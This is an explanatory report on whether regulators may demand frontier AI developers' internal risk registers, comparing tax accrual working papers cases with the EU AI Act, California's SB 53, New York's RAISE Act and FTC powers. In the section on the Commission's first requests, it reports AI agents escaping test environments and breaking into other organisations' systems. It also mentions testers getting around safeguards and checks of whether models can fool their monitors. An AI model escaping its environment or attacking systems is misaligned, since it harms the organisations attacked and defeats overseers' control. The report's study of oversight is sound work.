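# Regulators' access to AI developers' internal registers of known risks

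## What an internal risk register contains and what a demand without suspicion is

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They test how their models could cause serious harm and document the scores, any safeguards that failed, and their judgements about how much danger remains. A risk register is a firm's internal list of the risks it has identified, with its assessment of each and what it has done about them. It may be a single file or spread over several documents.

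A regulator with access to the register would learn where the firm thinks its models are weakest. A demand without suspicion is a compulsory request for the register, made without evidence, or even a specific concern, that the firm has broken a rule. The dispute is over whether regulators may make such demands. Courts in the United States and Canada have argued for more than forty years over a similar question, whether a tax authority may read a company's own list of its doubtful tax positions.

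### The tax counterpart

Canada, like many other countries, collects income tax by self-assessment. The taxpayer calculates the tax and reports it in a return, which the authority checks afterwards. Chief Justice Noël (2017) explained in *BP Canada Energy Company v. Minister of National Revenue* that the system works this way because whoever earns the income is best placed to identify and compute what is taxable. A company does not have to settle every doubt in the authority's favour. Where both sides have an arguable case, the company may file on the basis that suits it best, and the authority's auditors have to find the weak points through their own checks. A treatment that the authority might successfully challenge is called an uncertain tax position.

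Under financial reporting law, a company has little choice but to write such doubts down, even if it might prefer not to. A company with publicly traded shares must issue financial statements certified by an independent auditor, and an auditor cannot certify accounts that ignore tax the company may yet have to pay. The company therefore sets aside a reserve, an amount in its accounts for tax that will fall due if its positions fail, and shows the auditor how it calculated the figure. Tax accrual working papers are the documents in which the company or its auditor lists the uncertain positions, assesses them and calculates the reserve. If a position lasts from one year to the next, the company re-evaluates the reserve each year. Much of the dispute over access arises because the tax authority wants to read a document that the company had to write to protect investors.

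The papers in the BP Canada case show what such a document looks like. A Canadian subsidiary of the oil company BP prepared them for its auditors, and they had four parts:

- the issue, meaning the tax treatment that the authority might overturn
- the analysis that led the company to class it as uncertain
- the "tax at risk", the amount by which tax and interest could rise if the authority challenged the treatment and won
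- the reserve, which was the total of those amounts for the year

BP Canada gave the tax authority the amounts and the total but blacked out the issues and the analysis. The figures were hard to interpret on their own. They looked much larger than the extra tax the authority proposed to charge, suggesting that its auditor had missed something, but BP Canada then showed that the opposite was true. The company had also reserved against its positions at 100 percent, which Noël attributed to cautious accounting, not weak positions.

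### What frontier developers write down

The fullest description of a risk register for AI is a proposal. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) recommends that developers keep one central document and update it continuously. Each risk would have a named owner, a level before safeguards and a level after them, called the residual risk. The entry would also include the indicators the firm watches, measures of how well its safeguards work, the strength of safeguard required at each level of danger, and an action plan with dates and resources.

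*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes an illustrative register with five rows. One row covers the risk that a test for dangerous capabilities misses an important one. It is rated 10, with a rising trend and no date of last assessment. A register can thus record doubts about the firm's own testing as well as its models. Gomez and colleagues suggest using incident history, near misses, evaluation results and security assessments as inputs to the register.

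Evidence of what developers record is patchier, and it is best for evaluation results. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria. OpenAI's policy provided for a Capabilities Report, which goes to an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a Safeguards Report on planned protections. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, similar reports went to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues caution that practice may differ from these written commitments. The evidence in such reports can also be less objective than a test score. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review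 of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because its models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests to be informative.

Developers have documented some safeguard weaknesses in detail, usually after the fact. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant only for internal use had stopped the system from blocking or logging dangerous requests. Anthropic used another of its models to check every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful output. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The episode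 has most of what a register entry needs: a fault, an investigation and a judgement about the harm. It also shows how a problem can be missing from a register, because with logging off, Anthropic had nothing to enter until somebody went back to the raw transcripts.

Outsiders also find weaknesses in developers' systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around safeguards at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used the results to strengthen those safeguards. The companies presumably hold written details of these faults, but it would be a guess to say they track them all in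 one place. Anthropic has also reported finishing a "comprehensive internal report" on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.

The evidence that developers keep incident logs is more indirect. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, since superseded, Anthropic committed to developing internal safety procedures for incident scenarios. A firm with such procedures presumably logs its incidents, but the policy describes only the procedures.

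OpenAI's policy makes its Safety Advisory Group responsible for assessing residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes most of developers' work on residual risk as implicit and scattered among safety documentation and system cards, which accompany a model's release. A safety case for a conventional safety-critical system would record every action taken on a residual risk. In the paper's example, training on human ratings reduces harmful answers but can make a model more sycophantic, and someone then has to "own" or accept that second risk. It is not publicly known how often developers record that acceptance and who gave it.

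Internal dissent is the category with the least public material. Outsiders can see some of the channels for dissent but very little of what staff raise through them. Anthropic's May 2025 policy let staff notify the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously of possible noncompliance. Gomez and colleagues cite a rare public example of internal challenge, a review Anthropic published in 2025 in which an internal stress-testing team assessed the company's own pilot report on sabotage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its whistleblowing policy.

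No developer has publicly shown that it keeps all of this in one register. NVIDIA comes closest on paper, with a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" that it maps to its assets. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA and OpenAI their highest marks for tracking risks, but could not tell how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta combine their risk data. The median score for having a central function to coordinate risk management was zero. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has its signatories compile a list of the systemic risks they identify, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), but a list of risks is much less than a register that also includes assessments and remedies.

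Most general risk management standards include recording and reporting as a routine activity, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier AI practice often fits established risk management poorly. A regulator who asks for "the register" may be asking for a document the firm has not yet put together.

### One entry of each kind

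The four parts of the BP Canada papers make a useful template. Both entries below are invented.

| Part | Tax entry | AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | The company deducted $8 million of interest on a loan from a sister company. The authority might treat the loan as share capital and refuse the deduction. | The filter for questions about biological weapons misses some requests that a user spreads over several conversations. |
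| Analysis | The loan has no repayment date, which helps the authority. The company paid the interest on time, which helps the company. | Testers got 9 of 60 such requests past the filter. One evaluator thinks the answers would help a novice; another disagrees. |
| Amount at risk | $2 million of tax and $0.2 million of interest. | High severity, low likelihood: 10 on the firm's own 25-point scale. |
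| Total reserve | $8 million, made up of this position and two others worth $5.8 million. | None. The nearest thing is a judgement that the model's overall residual risk is low enough for release. |
| Remedy | No separate part. | Extra monitoring now and a new filter in six weeks. The head of safeguards owns the risk. |

The issue and the analysis in a tax file have close counterparts in an AI risk register. A tax department knows what the company did but is unsure how a court would classify it, while AI evaluators are unsure what will happen in the world. The amount at risk has only a partial counterpart, because ratings can rank entries but cannot be added together. The reserve has no counterpart. A company can pay for a failed tax position with money it has set aside, but some of the harms that frontier developers assess would be irreversible.

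Unlike tax papers, an AI register includes the remedy, which makes a leak more dangerous. Leaked tax positions could cost the company money, while a leaked list of unrepaired safeguards could help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues count this among the risks of any disclosure of internal safeguards.

### Documents that are not the register

Developers publish several documents that overlap with the register. One is the safety framework, a policy that sets out in advance how the firm will identify, assess and limit severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists Google's Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as examples from its members. The register contains what the firm found when it applied the framework's rules and procedures.

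A published risk report is closer, because it argues from findings to a conclusion about present risk, but the developer chooses what goes in. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for both redactions and external review. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI welcomes these reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, Anthropic gave it further material that the public had not seen, so the published text was not the whole record.

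An incident report covers one event that has already happened, while a register also covers harms that may never happen. The same fault can appear in several of these documents. For example, Anthropic found the gap involving the contractor chats, investigated it internally and then described it in a risk report.

### Three kinds of demand

Regulators can ask for internal records in three ways. One is to ask a question prompted by a specific finding. The BP Canada dispute began this way, when an auditor who could not trace a payment of refund interest looked through two accounts and asked for the papers behind certain entries. Such a question is limited because the firm can finish answering it.

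A standing power to inspect has no such built-in limit. Canada's Income Tax Act lets an authorised person examine, "at all reasonable times", any document that may relate to tax payable, for any purpose connected with administering the Act. The tax authority eventually relied on this power alone to insist on BP Canada's list, even after the company had answered its concerns. The Federal Court of Appeal rejected that use of the power.

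A duty to file requires every firm the law covers to submit certain information on a schedule, as with tax returns, so the regulator does not have to ask each time. In AI, California's SB 53 requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Where the law sets the contents of a list, the threshold for including an item and the filing date, the result is a statutory list rather than whatever the firm happens to have written down.

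Inspection and filing can both be demands without suspicion. An inspector takes the firm's existing records, including any gaps, whereas a duty to file can make the firm write a document it would not otherwise have produced.

Voluntary access falls outside all three. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI chose to take part in a risk assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which involved more direct access to non-public information than earlier evaluations. A regulator's demand matters most for a firm that would have declined to take part.

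There are four main views on what access a regulator should have:

- Under general inspection, a regulator with power to examine a firm's records could read the register like any other record, without giving a reason.
- Under a stated-reason rule, the regulator would first have to name the specific question that it needs the register to answer.
- Under a statutory list, the firm's own papers would stay private and every frontier developer would file a list in a form that the law lays down.
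- Under independent review, an institution outside the firm would examine its records or judgements, or check the auditors who do, and the regulator would rely on that work instead of routinely reading the register itself.

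## What AI laws let regulators demand today

The European Union gives its regulator the broadest power to demand a frontier developer's internal records, and the regulator can use it without suspecting a breach. California and New York rely on summaries that firms write for the state. US federal agencies have general powers that predate AI, and the United Kingdom depends on firms' cooperation. No public account describes a regulator demanding a whole risk register, so the reach of these powers still depends partly on how the statutes are read.

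### Documents and information in the EU

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, including American ones. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them. Article 55 places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models. These providers must assess and reduce the risks from their models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) summarises.

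Article 91 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Commission request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Article 53, which covers technical documentation of the model, and Article 55. It can also request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Commission does not have to allege a breach or explain why it chose that provider. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent, but does not have to.

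On its face, the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand information from a developer without suspecting a violation. The Commission could say it is checking whether the developer has properly assessed its systemic risks, as every developer of a model with systemic risk must do. The conditions are stricter when the request comes from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel must substantiate its request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks.

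A risk register probably falls within Article 91 of the EU AI Act, because entries about systemic risks are either part of the documentation under Article 55 or information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer's assessment was adequate. If the developer has no single register, the phrase "any additional information" may also allow the Commission to ask it to compile scattered records. A developer would have stronger grounds for withholding entries on matters the Act does not regulate.

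Canada's inspection power looked as broad as the one in Article 91 until the Federal Court of Appeal limited it in the BP Canada case. An EU court could find similar limits in Article 91, perhaps in the word "necessary". The EU power has applied only since August 2026, so there has been little time to test it.

### Evaluations of the model itself

Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model directly if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission must give "the purpose and reasons" when it requests access to a model, but only a purpose when it requests documents. The reason can be a general risk, so the Commission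 need not suspect the particular firm.

The same article lets the AI Office ask about some of what a risk register would cover. Before requesting access, the AI Office may talk to the provider about its internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. The article describes this as a dialogue to gather information and does not separately require the provider to produce documents. If the provider is evasive, the Commission can still use its powers under Article 91.

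The Commission set out how much access evaluators can get in Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026. They may get access to source code, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the provider cannot see which weaknesses they are testing for. Independent experts can evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with the provider over at least the previous 12 months.

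Evaluators with full access to a model could discover a fault that the firm has never noticed. But to learn whether the firm had noticed a fault months earlier and judged it acceptable, they would need the firm's records, such as its risk register.

Before these powers applied, the Commission depended on developers to grant access voluntarily. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered access to a cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement on access. The Commission has since been building secure environments to test advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) relays from the German outlet Heise. Its capacity is modest, with only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff working on AI safety, as the title of Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff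 members of European Commission’s AI Office* indicates.

### What refusal costs and who sees the answers

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently ignores a request for information or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Removing awkward entries from a register before handing it over would therefore expose the provider to the same maximum fine as withholding the register. The provider remains responsible even if its lawyers send the answer.

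It is harder to detect an entry missing from a provider's list of known risks than to fine the provider for the omission. An insider may be the only person who can tell the European Commission that the list is incomplete. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes the AI Office's reporting tool for people who work with model providers.

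A provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Article 78 is the main confidentiality rule, and it also protects information firms submit under the EU's Code of Practice. Under Recital 167, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, authorities should protect trade secrets, confidential business information and security interests. Once formal proceedings are open, the July regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets, subject to the accused firm's right to see the evidence. The firm's employees see only redacted versions of the documents behind the findings.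 Named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts see the fuller file and must keep it confidential.

These rules are meant to keep a register from competitors and attackers. They do not stop the Commission from using it against the firm that wrote it, and the July regulation expressly allows the use of information needed to prove an infringement. Giving the AI Office a copy would also add another place from which a list of unrepaired safeguards could leak. Independent experts must have security protocols, but the Commission's spokesman gave no specifics when journalists asked in May 2026 how it would secure its access to models.

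### What the Code of Practice makes firms write

Article 91 would be less useful if firms had little on file, a problem that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) addresses. The code is voluntary, but a provider can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk.

When a signatory to the Code compiles its list of risks, it must consider what it has learned from monitoring the model after release, from serious incidents and from near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of those risks, writes scenarios for the systemic ones, estimates how large they are and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. This produces most of what a risk register contains, although the Code does not require firms to keep it all in one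 file.

The filing duties are narrower. Signatories give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and report on the measures they have implemented. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories' model reports must describe how the firm has used the model, including to develop other models. The measure that requires a firm to list risks does not itself require the firm to submit the list.

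At least once a year after releasing a model, a signatory to the Code must assess whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework. The assessment must include any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them. The Code's measure on notifying the AI Office covers the framework and its updates but does not mention the assessment, so the AI Office might have to request it.

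The Code also gives a reason to keep records before a serious incident occurs. Information that could explain the incident "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the firm learns of it. Signatories agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though this falls well short of immunity.

Developers that have not signed the Code are still subject to Article 91. They may have fewer standardized documents, so the Commission may have to ask more questions to find out what they know.

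### The Commission's first requests

The Commission used its new power within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which is hard to reconcile with a report from three days earlier, but it describes the requests more clearly. One set covered model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other set, on transparency and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

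The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, later said that they had gone to all the main AI companies and that all had replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. In practice, this looks like a demand without suspicion, because a developer did not need to have had an incident to receive the questions, although several incidents over the summer had made the subject urgent. As Virkkunen described them, the questions covered firms' security measures, their use of outside experts and their monitoring of models on the market, all of which a firm could describe without listing its known weaknesses.

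The Commission put more pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models attacked other organisations. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Accounts differ on when the Commission asked about the incidents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that it questioned both companies in October, while Virkkunen said that specific questions went out on 6 November. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

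In November, Virkkunen asked the companies how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and how the companies had changed their practices. She said she needed to ask because the Commission still lacked a full picture. The companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

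Her account only partly supports giving regulators access to registers. The Commission could have used a firm's own log to find incidents that the firm had recorded but not reported, and to check whether the firm had noticed the underlying weakness beforehand. But the log would not have included incidents that the firm had missed, so a regulator that relied on registers alone would miss whatever the firms missed.

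The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The July regulation lets the Commission use its information powers, including requests like these, before it opens proceedings.

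Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts some research and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's unnamed sources argue instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. KultureGeek likewise points to the duty under Article 55 to assess risks that arise from a model's development.

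Whether the Act covers internal tests matters for registers because Article 91 lets the Commission ask for what it needs to assess compliance with the Act. If the Act does not cover an internal test, the Commission may be unable to demand an entry about it, unless the entry also bears on a model that the firm has released. This could exclude some of the most important entries, those about a new model that only the firm's own staff are using so far. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach before it asks for information, but that would not help it obtain these entries.

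### Summaries for California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments (Gray and Noveroske, 2026, *How GCs Can Get Ahead of California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence*). The summaries cover developers' internal use of their models, so California receives information that the EU may have to argue it is entitled to.

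The state needs no reason to get the summary, but the developer decides what goes into it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code specifies what firms must disclose about internal deployments. They suggest disclosing, among other things, how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the firm has tested a model's ability to fool its monitors. These details would make a summary more like the register, though a firm could still describe a failed test vaguely as "further work under way".

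*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, proposes a common standard for California, New York and the EU to fill the same gap. A developer would write a new report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It would describe the safeguards and the residual risk, and argue that the model is safe to use. It would submit indicators about threats from its own staff mainly in confidence. Regulators would get a better summary than the law demands, but the developer would still be writing it for them.

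SB 53 does not expressly authorize the Office of Emergency Services to demand the assessment behind a summary. The Attorney General, who enforces the Act, might obtain it through an investigation or lawsuit. Developers may redact their published frameworks and transparency reports, but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

Developers have a separate duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute doesn't define "discover", so Gray and Noveroske advise firms to settle what it means. An internal register could become important evidence of when a firm discovered an incident. If the firm made an entry on 1 March and filed its report on 10 April, the state could argue that the deadline had long passed.

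SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's Public Records Act, so competitors and journalists cannot get them through an ordinary records request. The state may share them with other parts of government. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the EU's percentage fines. They also apply to a firm that breaks its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking it.

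New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with the governor brought it close to California's SB 53, and it now requires published frameworks and reports on the risks of internal use. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, it gives the regulator an account of the firm's assessments rather than the assessments themselves. Illinois relies more on outside examiners, through mandatory audits.

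### Federal powers and the threat to state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, has the federal power that comes closest to letting a regulator demand information without suspecting wrongdoing. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to file special reports or answer specific questions about their business, conduct and practices. It can use this power to study an industry, even if it doesn't suspect the companies it questions. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, about companion chatbots. It asked, among other things, how the companies tested for harm to children before and after release.

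The FTC could order a frontier developer to provide its list of known risks. A company that refuses can face a court order and daily penalties. But the FTC regulates commerce and has little experience judging whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The FTC Act bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

The FTC can also use a more targeted tool, the civil investigative demand, to compel documents, testimony or written answers. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply to it. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide probe of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. If the agency uses civil investigative demands in that probe, it will have to tell the companies what conduct is in question, which it would not have to do in a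 special-report order.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed, but never finalized, a reporting rule for frontier AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. Developers training models above a computing threshold would have had to report every quarter on their activities, their security measures and the results of adversarial tests. The proposal rested on an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. It would have gone further than SB 53 in one respect, by requiring test results, not just a summary of the firm's assessment.

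State filing duties have federal opponents. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so only Congress, a valid federal rule or a court could displace SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If a weaker federal standard replaced them, the federal government could lose the states' summaries without gaining access to anything better. Some of the legal challenges may also be brought on free speech grounds.

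### The United Kingdom

The UK has no law that specifically requires frontier developers to hand over their risk records. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies, which has worked better than the law would suggest. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that the institute was the only European authority to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model directly, while the European Commission was still holding meetings about it. But companies can refuse without penalty and can choose what to share.

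### The powers compared

The table sorts the main powers by the kind of demand they allow. The UK is absent because its arrangements are voluntary.

| Kind of demand | Power | Reason needed | Cost of refusal | Does it reach the register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question prompted by a finding | EU questions about incidents, November 2026 | Purpose; in practice, known incidents | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Only the parts that answer the questions |
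| Question prompted by a finding | FTC civil investigative demand | Conduct under investigation | Court order | Relevant documents |
| Standing power to inspect | EU Article 91 | Purpose only | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Probably, where the AI Act covers the risk |
| Standing power to inspect | EU Article 92 | Purpose and reasons | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Mainly reaches the model |
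| Standing power to inspect | FTC section 6(b) | No suspicion needed | Court order and daily penalties | Possibly, if the order asks for it |
| Duty to file | EU Code of Practice | None, but signatories only | Harder to show compliance with the Act | Framework and reports |
| Duty to file | California's SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Summary only |
| Duty to file | New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Summary only |

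Developers must file some documents without being asked, but they write those documents for the regulator. To get the register itself, a regulator would have to choose to use other powers that might cover it, and the strongest of these may not apply to models still in internal testing. None of these regimes requires developers to file a list of known risks, with the law defining what the list must contain and which risks are serious enough to include.

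## The case for reaching the register through general inspection powers

Under general inspection powers, a regulator could read a risk register as it reads any other record, without first suspecting the firm. Supporters can point out that the register already exists, and that a frontier developer that has tested its safeguards knows which of them failed. Without the register, a regulator would have to spend public money finding the same failures again, and would probably miss some. If the developer's own account of its weak points bears on whether it has obeyed the law, there seems little reason to keep that account from the regulator.

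The US government has made this argument most fully about tax. *Textron Inc. v. United States*, a brief the Department of Justice filed with the Supreme Court in April 2010, argues that the two sides in a tax dispute never start out equal, because the company has all the information and may report its tax in the way that costs it least. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, then has to work out which items to challenge. The 2001 return of Textron, an aerospace and defence conglomerate, ran to more than 4,000 pages, and its senior tax lawyer conceded that the IRS could not always spot every uncertain position the company had identified. IRS agents were spending considerable time looking for doubtful items in corporate returns, time they could have spent discussing them with the company.

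### Asking for assurance

Two Supreme Court rulings established that US agencies can demand records without evidence of a breach. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing and marketing practices. An appeals court upheld the order, the producers reported on how they had complied, and the FTC accepted their reports. About four years later, with no evidence that anyone had resumed the old practices, the FTC demanded much more detailed reports, including prices and terms of sale since January 1944. Morton Salt and International Salt refused, calling the demand a fishing expedition.

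The Court assumed for the sake of argument that the salt companies were right, and ruled for the FTC anyway. Judges cannot go looking for evidence without a case before them, but Congress can give an agency that job. Like a grand jury, the agency may investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it ..." The inquiry must fall within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. A company that thinks a demand excessive should first ask the agency to narrow it, which neither salt company had done. One of them warned that the FTC might next make carmakers file automobiles with their reports, and the Court replied that the power to require reports would stop well short of that.

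The FTC's order rested partly on section 6(b), the power it used in 2025 to question companies about companion chatbots. If the FTC ordered a developer to provide its list of known risks, it would therefore start with a favourable precedent, at least for risks within its remit.

The second ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Powell* (1964), concerned a laundry in Pennsylvania. The IRS summoned its president, Powell, to produce records for 1958 and 1959. It had already examined those returns once, and the time limit for charging more tax had passed unless there had been fraud. Powell asked what grounds the IRS had for suspecting fraud, and the agent would not tell him. An appeals court sided with Powell, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision. If the IRS had to prove its suspicion first, the Court reasoned, it would have to litigate the very subject it wanted to investigate.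 To enforce a summons, the IRS has to show only that:

- the investigation has a legitimate purpose
- the records may be relevant to that purpose
- it does not already have the information
- it has followed the administrative steps that the tax code requires

A taxpayer can still defeat a summons by proving that the IRS issued it for an improper purpose, such as harassment or pressure to settle another dispute. Three dissenting justices wanted the IRS to show that it was not acting capriciously once the ordinary time limit had passed. None of the four conditions for enforcing a summons concerns how sensitive the records are or why the taxpayer wrote them. Companies later cited both points in trying to protect their lists of doubtful tax positions.

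### The auditor's copy of the list

The U.S. Supreme Court considered tax accrual working papers in *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984). During a routine audit of the oil company Amerada Hess, the IRS found $7,830 of questionable payments from a "special disbursement account". It opened a criminal investigation and issued a summons for every file that Arthur Young, the company's independent auditor, held on it. Amerada told Arthur Young not to comply.

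Besides a list, such papers may contain the auditor's records of interviews with company staff, opinions on whether a tax treatment is valid, and analysis of the worst case. The Court said they pinpoint the "soft spots" on a return, which made them highly relevant to a tax inquiry. By law, the IRS may examine records that "may be relevant or material". The Court read this to include records of only potential relevance, because the IRS cannot know whether a paper matters before reading it.

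The appeals court had invented a protection for auditors' papers because it feared that companies would hide things from their auditors if the IRS could read the papers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the protection. An auditor has a duty to check the reserve and cannot rely on management's word. If management held information back, the auditor would have to refuse to give the accounts a clean opinion, and investors would take that as a warning. The Court did not believe that responsible managers would run this risk to hide a questionable tax position. It also did not think that access gave the IRS an unfair advantage, since the securities regulator or a private plaintiff suing over the accounts could obtain the same papers. The Court left it to Congress to narrow the power if it was too broad.

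### Textron's spreadsheet

*Arthur Young* did not settle whether a company could withhold its own papers under work-product protection, the US rule that shields material prepared for litigation from disclosure to an opponent. Textron claimed this protection for its list when the IRS asked for it.

In an audit that began in 2003, the IRS found nine deals in which a Textron subsidiary bought equipment from a foreign utility or transport operator and rented it back to the seller the same day. Such deals can move tax deductions from an organisation that cannot use them to one that can. Some are legitimate, but the IRS had put this type on its published list of tax-avoidance transactions. It issued a summons for all of Textron's tax accrual working papers for 2001, not just those on the nine deals.

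The main document was a spreadsheet. For each doubtful item, Textron's tax department entered the amount in dispute and its estimate of the IRS's chance of winning. Multiplying the two gave the reserve. In a hypothetical $10 million dispute that the IRS had a 30 percent chance of winning, the reserve would be $3 million. In-house tax lawyers had written notes and emails to support the figures. Textron showed the spreadsheet to its auditor, Ernst & Young, but did not let it keep a copy.

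Textron put the IRS's chance of success on some items at 100 percent. According to the Department of Justice, it also listed items that it planned to concede if the IRS found them. These entries are the best evidence for general inspection, because the company would keep the money only if the IRS failed to notice the items. An AI register could contain similar entries, such as one for a safeguard that the firm expects to fail against any determined attacker.

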